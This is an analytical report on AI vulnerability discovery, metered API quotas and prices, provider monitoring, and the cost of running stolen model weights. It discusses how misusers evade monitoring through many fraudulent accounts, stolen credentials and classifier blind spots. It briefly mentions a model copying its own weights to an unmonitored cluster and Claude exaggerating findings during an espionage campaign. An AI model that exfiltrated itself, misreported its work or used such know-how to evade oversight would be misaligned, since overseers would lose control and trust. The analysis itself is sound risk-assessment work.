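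DARPA's widely repeated figure of $152 per success also needs careful reading, because it counts patches as well as discoveries and can count the same flaw once for each team that succeeded on it. Dividing the total spending by the 72 distinct flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw. Less than a quarter of the money, $82,000, was spent on language models and the rest on other computing. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, reports more than 100,000 model requests and an accuracy above 90%.

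Google has published less about Big Sleep, its system for finding vulnerabilities. A Google spokesperson quoted in Dataconomy (2025) says that the system finds and reproduces each flaw without human help, and that an expert checks the report before Google sends it. Nobody can calculate a success rate from this without knowing the number of runs and rejected reports.

### When a test can do the checking

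Heelan's extra runs produced more true reports and proportionally more false ones, and he had to read them all, so his time was the bottleneck. The FFmpeg search avoided this with an automatic test. A standard tool watches how a program uses memory and stops the program if it reads or writes somewhere it shouldn't. The model has to supply an input that triggers the tool, which it can't do for an imaginary flaw. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

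Mozilla tried older models, including GPT-4, on its code and found that false reports made them impractical at scale. It credits the improvement since then to better models and to systems that build and run a test case for each suspected flaw. With such a system, a false report uses some machine time, but nobody has to read it.

An automatic test doesn't help if the search never produces the right input. According to Anthropic, other testing tools had run the faulty FFmpeg code five million times without catching the problem. These tools typically try huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes, so they had a good verifier and far more attempts than any language model, but their chance of success per attempt was too low.

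The test also works only for flaws that cause a crash or something equally visible. A website that shows one customer another customer's orders doesn't crash, and nothing in the software shows whether it was supposed to do that. A 2026 Google tool that looks for flaws of this kind has produced tens of thousands of findings, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. Dozens of the flaws it found in widely used web extensions and open-source projects qualified for an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and 12 had received one. SecurityBrief reports that several AI agents check each finding, but human reviewers still have to reproduce the confirmed ones because the model's assumptions are sometimes wrong.

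### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Even a reproducible crash doesn't show whether an attacker could use the flaw. The clearest counts come from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Stenberg, who leads the project, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an Anthropic scanning service sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November 2026, with files to reproduce them. He and the other maintainers spent days on the reports. They accepted 5 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

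By one standard, 91% of these reports were right, since 41 of the 45 identified a real mistake. By another, only 11% were, and the maintainers had to deal with eight other reports for each vulnerability. (Curl had also recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.)

The curl figures help in interpreting Anthropic's much larger totals. Anthropic (2026) reports that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix, so the 94.2% is closer in meaning to curl's 91% than to its 11%.

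Severity ratings differ in the same way. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Contractors hired by Anthropic had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 reports, so outside reviewers may give higher ratings than the people who know the software. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also doubts Anthropic's accuracy figure because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings (245) than maintainers had fixed (202). That argument is weaker, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details or learns that the issue was already known.

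An attacker cares only about flaws that work in an attack, so the stricter counts are the better guide to misuse. However, an attacker can test attacks automatically on a private copy of the software. Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview, a newer model, succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. If both models made the same number of attempts, the newer one succeeded about 90 times as often. Both had an easier target than real users' browsers, because the test version lacked Firefox's outer layers of protection.

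### The queue for human attention

Once a model finds real flaws often enough, people can't check and fix them as fast as it finds them. By November 2026 Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, and outside firms had reviewed about one in six. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including 3,225 that it sent without an outside check, and knew of fixes for 629. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". More runs would have made the queue longer without getting more flaws fixed.

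Repairs also take time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, says serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Mozilla did better, fixing 423 security bugs in April 2026 compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, but it has paid staff and was working on its own code.

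The queue of possible flaws to check slows defenders more than attackers. A maintainer has to assess every plausible report, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else and get users to install it. An attacker who needs only one way in can stop at the first flaw that works.

### What published cases leave out

Published success rates are likely to be higher than a new searcher should expect on a similar target, because few people write about searches that found nothing. If ten people each try a search with a one-in-ten chance of success, on average one of them will find something to publish, and readers will see only the successful search.

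The choice of target can bias the results in either direction. Heelan's first test used just enough code to include a flaw he already knew about, so his 8% is the success rate of a search already aimed at the right place. OpenBSD and FFmpeg are among the most thoroughly examined programs, and flaws may be much easier to find in neglected software. Curl is also heavily examined. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that a scan of 178,000 lines with Mythos Preview listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but hours of checking left only one, of low severity. Earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes, so there was less left to find.

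Experts also directed most of these searches. Heelan knew the code and told the model what kind of flaw to look for, and Mozilla's engineers spent months adapting their system to Firefox. Carlini and colleagues do say that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning, but they don't say how often this failed.

Outsiders can't yet check many of the claims. Anthropic announced more than 500 vulnerabilities in February 2026 and named three examples. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, could find no catalogue entry for any of the three. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the later findings had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched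 flaws. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each withheld report, which will later prove that the report existed but not that it was right.

The most serious gap for estimating the value of unlimited sampling is that these reports give totals but don't show how findings accumulated as runs increased. Nobody has published how many of the OpenBSD findings came from the first 100 runs and how many from the last 100, so it's impossible to say what another 10,000 runs would have found. The cases also don't show a quota stopping a search that unmetered use would have finished. Heelan bought his runs from a provider, and a company could afford the $20,000 that the OpenBSD search cost.

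### Defenders and attackers with larger budgets

A defender can run the same search first and fix the flaws it finds. Suppose the defender finishes this before an attacker starts searching the same program with the same model. A flaw then helps the attacker only if all the defender's runs miss it and at least one of the attacker's runs finds it. If both make the same number of runs, the chance of this is at most 25% for any one flaw, however easy or hard it is to find. The maximum rises to 72% if the attacker makes ten times as many runs as the defender, and falls to 3.5% if the defender makes ten times as many as the attacker.

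A larger budget therefore helps whichever side has it, but the attacker needs only one success. If the program has 20 flaws, each at that 3.5% maximum, the attacker has a 51% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed.

This calculation assumes that both sides tend to find the same flaws, and there is some evidence that they do. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that another company's AI system had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Google Cloud says that Big Sleep, with help from Google's intelligence on hackers, found a flaw in the SQLite database that only attackers knew about and were about to use.

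The assumption of instant repair is much less realistic, because many users install updates late. Until they do, a defender's discovery can help attackers, since the published fix shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn a public description of a flaw and its fix into a working attack without further human help, in one case in under a day and for less than $2,000.

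Anthropic thinks attackers may gain more in the short term and defenders in the long term. Its main argument is that tools that test programs with random inputs also raised fears of helping attackers, and they are now a standard part of defence. Mozilla's technology chief for Firefox also thinks the advantage is moving to defenders, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. These are forecasts by organisations with a stake in the answer, and nobody has comparable figures from attackers, who don't publish their searches.

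Mozilla offers one piece of evidence that a defence can withstand extra runs. After researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's protections by the same general route, its engineers changed the design to close the route instead of fixing each flaw separately. In logs from the 2026 search, the models tried that route many times and failed. While an attacker can get around a single fix by finding a similar flaw, a design change can bring the chance of success for a whole class of attacks so close to zero that more attempts add almost nothing.

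## What metered and monitored services allow

None of the published searches for flaws ran into a provider's quota, and current quotas are high enough to explain that. OpenAI and Anthropic sort customers who connect their own software to a model into tiers, each with a monthly spending limit and caps on requests and tokens per minute. The table gives the limits for the lowest and highest standard paid tiers in November 2026, as listed in each company's *Rate limits*. They apply to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, and to the Fable 5 models, the most capable that Anthropic sells to the general public.

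| Tier | Monthly spending limit | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build (lowest) | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Grow (highest) | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic Start (lowest) | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 new input and 100,000 output |
| Anthropic Scale (highest) | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4 million new input and 800,000 output |

Input is the text sent to a model, and output is the text it generates. Anthropic's cap on input doesn't count cached text, which its servers have kept ready from an earlier request.

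The higher tiers are easy to reach. A customer reaches OpenAI's Grow tier after buying a total of $500 in credit. Anthropic moves customers up automatically based on their usage history and standing. New customers may start below the limits in the table, partly to prevent fraud. Large customers can arrange a Custom tier with Anthropic that has no monthly limit.

### Whether quota or price binds first

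The number of attempts that fit within these limits depends on the mix of tokens. In a long run with tools, the model rereads the record of its earlier work before each new step, so most tokens are repeats, and providers charge much less for repeats read from a cache. Suppose an attempt of 50 million tokens consists of 48 million cached tokens, 1.5 million new input tokens and 500,000 output tokens. Two such attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $92, close to the $85 that AISI gives for 100 million tokens, so this mix is probably realistic.

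OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices per million tokens of $10 for new input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8, $0.20 and $40. OpenAI charges 25% more for new input that it stores in the cache, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same surcharge for short-term storage. At these prices, an attempt of 50 million tokens costs about $92 with Astra and $45 with Fable 5.2.

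| Tier and model | Attempts a day within the token limit | Attempts a day within the spending limit | Time to spend the month's limit at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build, GPT-6 Astra | 29 | 0.2 | 5 hours |
| OpenAI Grow, GPT-6 Astra | 1,152 | 73 | 1.9 days |
| Anthropic Start, Fable 5.2 | 288 | 0.4 | 1 hour |
| Anthropic Scale, Fable 5.2 | 2,304 | 149 | 1.9 days |

The spending limit binds long before the token limit in every row. Caching doesn't account for this. Without it, an attempt would cost about $520 with Astra and the customer would reach the spending limit even sooner. (The table counts cached tokens against OpenAI's limit. If OpenAI doesn't count them, its token limit is looser still.)

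Few people can spend $200,000 a month, so price limits most users of the top tiers before any quota does. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that cost is an important barrier particularly for groups with limited resources that attack many targets and don't need to succeed against all of them. Such a group would be constrained by the price of each attempt but would probably never reach a limit on tokens per minute.

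Earlier sections compared a customer who can make 100 attempts with a weight holder who can make 10,000. For full-length attempts of 50 million tokens, the top tiers allow about 2,200 a month with Astra and 4,500 with Fable 5.2. Making 10,000 would cost roughly $920,000 with Astra or $450,000 with Fable 5.2. For shorter attempts, the gap between the two users can disappear. Heelan's search of Linux code used about 100,000 input tokens per run, so 10,000 runs would need a billion. A customer on OpenAI's Grow tier could send that many in 25 minutes, and the input would cost about $10,000 with Astra at full price, or around a tenth of that with caching.

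Quotas used to matter much more. When Claude 3 was current, Anthropic also capped tokens per day. One of its higher tiers allowed 10 million a day for Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in that family, so a single attempt of 50 million tokens would have taken five days. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, recorded that OpenAI raised the lowest tier's limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute. The old limit allowed 43 million tokens a day, slightly less than one attempt uses.

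Providers set these limits mainly for reasons other than preventing harmful searches. OpenAI lists misuse first, but its example is someone flooding the service to disrupt it, and its other two reasons are fair access and managing the load on its machines. It also advises companies that build products on its models to cap each user's volume and consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds the cap. Such a cap is more relevant to misuse, because exceeding it can prompt someone to look at what the user is doing.

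### The price of a simulated attack

Published estimates of what it costs to run an attack through a metered service differ by a factor of more than 100. The highest is from *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026), which puts the cost of Claude Mythos Preview's attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, at $12,500 each, or $125,000 for all ten.

Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, worked out where the figure of $12,500 per attempt comes from. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* gives the model's prices as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Multiplying the whole allowance by the output price gives $12,500. This is the maximum, since an attempt would cost that much only if the model wrote all 100 million tokens.

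The costs that AISI published in July 2026, based on advertised prices, are far lower. An attempt cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Pricing every token as output would have given $2,500 per attempt with either Opus model, 29 times the published cost. At Opus prices, 100 million cached tokens would cost $50, so an attempt could cost $85 only if more than nine-tenths of the tokens were cached.

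None of the models that AISI priced had finished The Last Ones, so $85 is not the price of a successful attack. Mythos Preview did finish it, and its prices were five times those of Opus 4.6. Crosley therefore estimates that an attempt cost a few hundred dollars, and multiplying $85 by five gives $425. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts, so each completion would have cost about $1,400, compared with nearly $42,000 at Breunig's price. The $425 figure assumes that Mythos Preview used cached tokens in the same proportion as Opus, and AISI hasn't published a bill that would confirm this.

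Breunig used his figure to argue that defenders have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. A lower price doesn't undermine that argument, because it applies to both sides, but it lets more people afford to attack. A criminal with a few thousand dollars could pay for several attempts at $425 each but couldn't afford one at $12,500.

### What monitoring adds

If neither quotas nor prices stop a determined customer, a metered service differs from stolen weights mostly in what the provider can see and do. Anthropic describes several layers of protection, including training the model, enforcing its policies in real time, and looking for new kinds of misuse.

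The fastest layer is the set of filters around the model, called classifiers. A classifier can block a request, or the provider can send the request to a weaker model. For most applications, when Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request, Anthropic routes it to Opus 4.8 if it concerns cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if it concerns biology. A customer who pays for Fable may therefore get an older model's answers on the tasks where misuse is most likely. Monitoring then lowers that customer's chance of success per attempt, even if nobody closes the account.

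Other misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so a provider has to keep records to find it. By default, Anthropic retains 30 days of data from its Fable models for safety monitoring, though some organisations are exempt. It plans to let eligible customers keep the records in storage they control, where automated monitoring would run.

Providers can also check who the customer is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reduces the blocking for people whose security work would otherwise trigger it. It has three tiers:

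| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and building the tools for them | Organisations only | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations only, reviewed together with the US government | 25 |

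An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must supply its registration number and, for Red Team Access, evidence such as professional certifications or a record of published work. Anthropic keeps approved customers' logs by default and can narrow or withdraw their access if it sees a violation. It prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

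According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers where an organisation operates, whether anyone could force it to hand over its access, and whom its work ultimately serves. Anthropic limits the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells its models, because people can't yet review automated safety flags there.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same as for Fable 5.2. Only vetted security defenders and life scientists can buy Mythos 5.2, so an outsider can't get access by paying more. Someone who stole its weights could use the model without being vetted or paying Anthropic.

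### A simple model of detection

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and causes the provider to close the account with probability q, and that these two events are independent. The user keeps going until one of them happens. An attempt ends the process in success with probability p, and in closure without success with probability (1 − p)q. Otherwise the user tries again from the same position. The chance of ever succeeding is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

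p / (p + q − pq)

This is the cybersecurity section's formula for a target with an alarm, with the provider in place of the defender. If p is one in a thousand and q is one in a hundred, the chance of success is 9.1%, however large the quota. Without monitoring, that chance approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Monitored, q = 0.1% | Monitored, q = 1% | Monitored, q = 10% | 10,000 unmonitored attempts |
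|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 63% |

When p and q are both small, the chance depends almost entirely on their ratio. Monitoring barely affects a user whose attempts succeed much more often than they lead to closure, but it stops most users whose attempts rarely succeed, who would gain most from unlimited sampling. Routing requests to a weaker model moves a user down the table. If the weaker model succeeds a tenth as often, the 9.1% chance falls to 1%.

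In the 9.1% example, the account lasts 91 attempts on average. A quota of 300 attempts already gives the user an 8.8% chance of success, so raising the quota to 10,000 adds only 0.3 percentage points. Someone with stolen weights has a 26% chance of success within 300 attempts and can keep trying.

q also depends on the length of each attempt. An attempt of tens of millions of tokens might involve 1,000 separate requests. If each request has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to closure, the whole attempt has a 9.5% chance. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's documentation gives an estimate of q for any kind of misuse, so the figures in the table are illustrative.

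### Delay, errors and extra accounts

In the model, the provider acts immediately, but in practice somebody may have to read the flagged requests first. Suppose the account closes a day after the first flagged attempt, and p and q are still one in a thousand and one in a hundred. A user who makes 100 attempts a day has an 18% chance of succeeding before the account closes, and one who makes 1,000 a day has a 67% chance.

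Quotas matter again in this case because they limit what a user can do before a reviewer responds. The limits on tokens per minute are the only published limits that spread an account's use over time, though they looked irrelevant over a month. A customer on either top tier can use a month's allowance in two days. If review takes a week, the customer may have used everything they could pay for before the provider closes the account.

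Detection errors also tend to be correlated, which the model doesn't account for. If a classifier misses a certain kind of harmful work once, it will probably miss it every time. Suppose the monitor can't recognise the work of half of all misusers, so q is zero for them, and q is 2% for the other half. The average is still 1%, but with an unlimited quota the first half will eventually succeed and the second half will succeed 5% of the time, so the overall chance of success is 52% instead of 9%. An average detection rate can therefore make monitoring look much more effective than it is.

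False alarms explain part of the delay. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, and each month the monitor flags 95% of misusers and 1% of honest customers. A provider that closed every flagged account automatically would lose about 100 honest customers for each misuser it stopped, so it needs people or further checks to sort the flagged accounts. Anthropic warns even approved security professionals that its safeguards may block some permitted work.

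Closing an account is also less final than in the model if the user can get another. With ten accounts that the provider detects independently, the 9.1% chance of success rises to 61%. If the provider recognises that one person controls all ten and closes them together, the chance falls back to about 9%. Identity checks probably help mainly by making each replacement account more expensive and helping the provider link the accounts, though they may do little to raise q for a given account.

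### What providers have caught

The best-documented misuse of a monitored service is a campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a small number of important decisions.

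Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying the organisations affected. Monitoring ended the campaign and produced a detailed record that would not exist if the group had run a stolen model. But it did not prevent the first intrusions. If the group broke into about one target in ten, the detection model predicts a 92% chance of at least one success, even with a 1% risk of account closure at each target. Stopping such a group before its first break-in would take a much higher q, or safeguards that lower p.

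A quota would not have helped much either. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, or a few hundred per minute. Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows 4,000 requests per minute.

GTG-1002 also needed people to check Claude's results, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported login details that didn't work. Even without monitoring, people would still have had to check them.

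Larger numbers come from what developers call distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Google reported the same month that its systems had detected a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models, while it was happening.

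Anthropic's figures imply a rough upper limit of 0.15% on q per exchange for this kind of use. Each of the 24,000 accounts could close only once, so there was at most one closure for every 670 of the 16 million exchanges. The true rate was lower if some accounts were still open when Anthropic counted them. An attempt at a hard task may need many exchanges, so q per attempt could be considerably higher.

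Distillation is especially hard to monitor. Individual requests may look like ordinary programming or mathematics questions, and nearly every answer is useful to the collector, so p is close to 1. A provider can only limit how much somebody collects. Requests for help with breaking into a bank should be easier to recognise, and the attacker may need hundreds of them before one works. According to Anthropic's numbers, one organisation can spread its use over thousands of accounts, which makes per-account limits a weak control unless the provider can link the accounts. But those numbers come from a company describing its competitors, and outsiders can't check them.

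Some people avoid both the bill and the identity check by using someone else's account. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described intruders who used stolen cloud logins to reach hosted language models, a practice it named LLMjacking. Sysdig estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. At that rate, a thief would reach the $200,000 monthly limit of a current top-tier account in just over four days.

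People also buy and sell such access. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it said had collected customers' stolen credentials, used them to get into its hosted OpenAI models, and resold the access. Microsoft said some of the buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. It obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 it named four of the people it held responsible, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

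Someone with a stolen account uses the model without paying, but the provider still keeps logs, runs classifiers and can cut off access. The rightful customer may also notice the bill. A stolen account is much less useful than stolen weights for repeated attempts, because heavy use exposes the theft.

We can't estimate from these cases what share of misuse providers detect, because they include only misuse that somebody noticed. They do show that stolen credentials are a weak point in any scheme that depends on knowing who the customer is. Anthropic's verification programme therefore requires customers with Defense Access to replace, at least every seven days, the digital keys that connect their software to the service. It will ban these keys in that tier from 15 December 2026.

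## What unmetered use would cost, and who would gain

Someone who steals a model escapes the provider's prices, filters and logs, but has to supply the chips to run it. The number of attempts they can make depends on how many chips they have, how many tokens each chip processes per second, and how much of the time the chips are in use.

Companies don't publish these figures for their best closed models. The closest public substitute is Kimi K3, the open-weight model that finished AISI's simulated company network once in ten attempts. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) uses it as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, which the paper puts in the same size range. The paper's benchmark, from the chip-industry research company SemiAnalysis, replays recorded programming sessions to measure how fast different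 chips run large models. More than 95% of the input in those sessions came from a cache. That is close to the mix in the last section's 50-million-token attempt, in which 48 million tokens were cached.

### One server and a thousand chips

Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, a software vendor's summary of the benchmark results, gives 6,083 tokens per second for each of Nvidia's B300 chips when every session receives 50 new tokens per second. The cloud company Nebius has charged $9.50 an hour for a B300 since 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The cost of an attempt is

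tokens per attempt × hourly price per chip / (3,600 × tokens per second per chip)

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For 50 million tokens this comes to about $22. One chip processes 526 million tokens a day, so a server with eight chips processes 4.2 billion, enough for 84 attempts. A cluster of 1,000 chips would manage about 10,500 attempts a day if each chip worked as efficiently as in the benchmark.

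The table shows how much these figures depend on use. The higher cost in each row is calculated at $10.85 an hour, the market price on 28 November reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Use of the chips | Tokens a day, one server | Attempts a day, one server | Attempts a day, 1,000 chips | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always busy, 50 tokens per second for each attempt | 4.2 billion | 84 | 10,500 | $22 to $25 |
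| The same speed, but idle half the time | 2.1 billion | 42 | 5,300 | $43 to $50 |
| Always busy, 200 tokens per second for each attempt | 1.4 billion | 28 | 3,500 | $65 to $74 |

A real service has produced similar numbers. DeepSeek's service processed 776 billion tokens on one day in February 2025, using an average of about 227 eight-chip servers, according to company figures reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. That is 3.4 billion tokens per server, with a smaller model and older chips.

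The estimate suits long runs with tools, in which the model mostly rereads its earlier work. DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports that each server processes 73,700 input tokens per second but generates only 14,800 output tokens, so a task that consists mainly of written reasoning would cost several times as much per token. Rents also change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the price of renting a B200, a cheaper chip related to the B300, rose 120% between January and October 2026.

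### Batching and idle time

To produce a token, a chip has to read a large part of the model's weights from memory. Batching lets the chip use the same read for many requests at once. Larger batches produce more tokens per hour in total, but each request gets its tokens more slowly. As *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) explains, the chip costs the same per hour either way, so each token costs more when batches are small.

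At 50 tokens per second, generating the 500,000 output tokens in our example attempt takes nearly three hours, and the server runs about ten attempts at once. At 200 tokens per second, this takes 42 minutes, but the server runs only about one attempt at a time and each costs three times as much. An intruder in a hurry might still choose the faster speed.

Private hardware is therefore most economical for someone who has many attempts to run at once. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running DeepSeek's V4 Pro model at $0.010 per million tokens with about 192 simultaneous sessions, and $0.120 with about six. Repeated sampling produces enough simultaneous requests to fill the batches, but a small group working through one intrusion at a time would pay for capacity it mostly doesn't use.

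### When the provider is cheaper

A large provider can run the same model for much less than a thief who rents chips. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* estimates that running Kimi K3 on B300 chips costs a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company) $0.103 per million tokens. At that rate, an attempt costs about $5 instead of $22. The difference comes from chip prices, since the estimate implies that a hyperscaler pays about $2.26 an hour for a B300 it owns. On Nvidia's GB300 system, which links 72 chips, an attempt costs about $2.

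Providers also waste less capacity than a thief would. They have enough customers to fill large batches, and other work for their machines when demand falls. On the day for which DeepSeek published figures, it used 278 servers at the busiest time and moved some of them to research at night. A thief who rents enough chips for their busiest hour keeps paying for them when there is no work to run.

These savings reach customers only if the provider passes them on, as DeepSeek apparently does. AISI estimated that an attempt of 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 at the advertised price. Based on SemiAnalysis's figures, a hyperscaler would spend about $1.10 to run it. The same attempt would cost about $4.60 on B300 chips rented from Nebius. Someone who downloads this model and rents hardware therefore pays about four times as much as a customer of the service, even if the chips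 are never idle.

Anthropic and OpenAI charge much more. The attempt that costs a thief $22 costs a customer $45 with Fable 5.2 and $92 with GPT-6 Astra, if we assume that those models are as expensive to run as Kimi K3. The thief comes out ahead of the Fable customer by keeping the chips busy more than about half the time. High prices aren't confined to closed models, either. AISI's estimate for 100 million tokens with the open-weight GLM-5.2 was $46, and SemiAnalysis's figures put a hyperscaler's cost at about $2.40. (AISI's attempts may have used the cache less, which would explain some of the gap.)

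Even where theft halves the price of an attempt, the extra attempts don't solve many more tasks. In the mixed collection from the mathematics section, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share. With $2,000 to spend on each task, a Fable customer would leave 29% unsolved, and a thief with an equally good model would leave 23%. With $200,000 per task, the shares would be 7.2% and 5.8%.

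Theft allows more attempts mostly because no one can cut the thief off, and less because sampling is cheaper. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of account closure, as in the last section, a customer whose attempts rarely succeed can make about 100 before losing access, however much money they have left, while the thief can make several thousand more.

### A criminal group, a company and a state

The next table applies the estimate to three hypothetical users, all of whom keep their chips busy and pay $9.50 an hour for each.

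| User | Chips | Rent for 30 days | Attempts in 30 days | Time for 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small criminal group | 8 | $55,000 | 2,500 | 4 months |
| Well-funded company | 1,000 | $6.8 million | 315,000 | 1 day |
| State | 10,000 | $68 million | 3.2 million | 3 hours |

The state could run all 10,000 attempts at once, so it would wait only as long as a single attempt takes.

A small criminal group might struggle to rent even one suitable server. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by March 2026 on-demand rental had sold out for every type of chip, and that half the providers it asked for 64 of Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips had none. Most rentals run for six months or more under negotiated contracts. Buying chips avoids the need for a rental provider but takes more money upfront. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the chips for running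 DeepSeek v3 cost at least $256,000, and they suggest that such costs can deter malicious users. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs more memory.

The group would also have to get the weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND study, counts 38 distinct ways to steal them and reports RAND's judgment of how feasible each was for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that groups with little capability could steal a model from a leading AI company. They are more likely to benefit if somebody else steals one and publishes it, which he thinks activists might do for ideological reasons. He doubts that a state would, because revealing the theft would harm it diplomatically. A public leak would add far more attempts in total than a private theft, since everyone who downloaded the model would run it on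 their own hardware.

A well-funded company can already buy attempts in bulk. The 315,000 attempts in the table would cost about $14 million with Fable 5.2, compared with $6.8 million in rent to run stolen weights, and saving half the bill is a poor reason to risk prosecution. Theft makes more sense for a company that the provider refuses to serve, or one that wants to train a competing model on the answers. For example, the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation would not have needed fraudulent accounts if they had had the weights.

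A state gains the most from privacy. GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign described in the last section, lost its accounts and left Anthropic with a record of its activity. A state that runs a stolen model in its own data centre leaves no such record with a provider, although the victims may still notice the intrusion.

Most of the other motives on Banerjee's list have little to do with the number of attempts. He says other countries might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, but gives reasons to doubt it, including the existence of open-weight models a couple of months behind. He also considers a model that copies its own weights to an unmonitored cluster, where it would face the same hardware limits as a human thief. Speeding up the thief's own AI research needs the most computing, and a state attempting it would be competing with companies that have far more chips.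 According to SemiAnalysis, AI companies sign single contracts for the equivalent of 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips.

### Whether running costs protect the weights

RAND's study focused on weights because they are expensive to produce. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the study's lead author, describes them as the culmination of many expensive steps and cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million.

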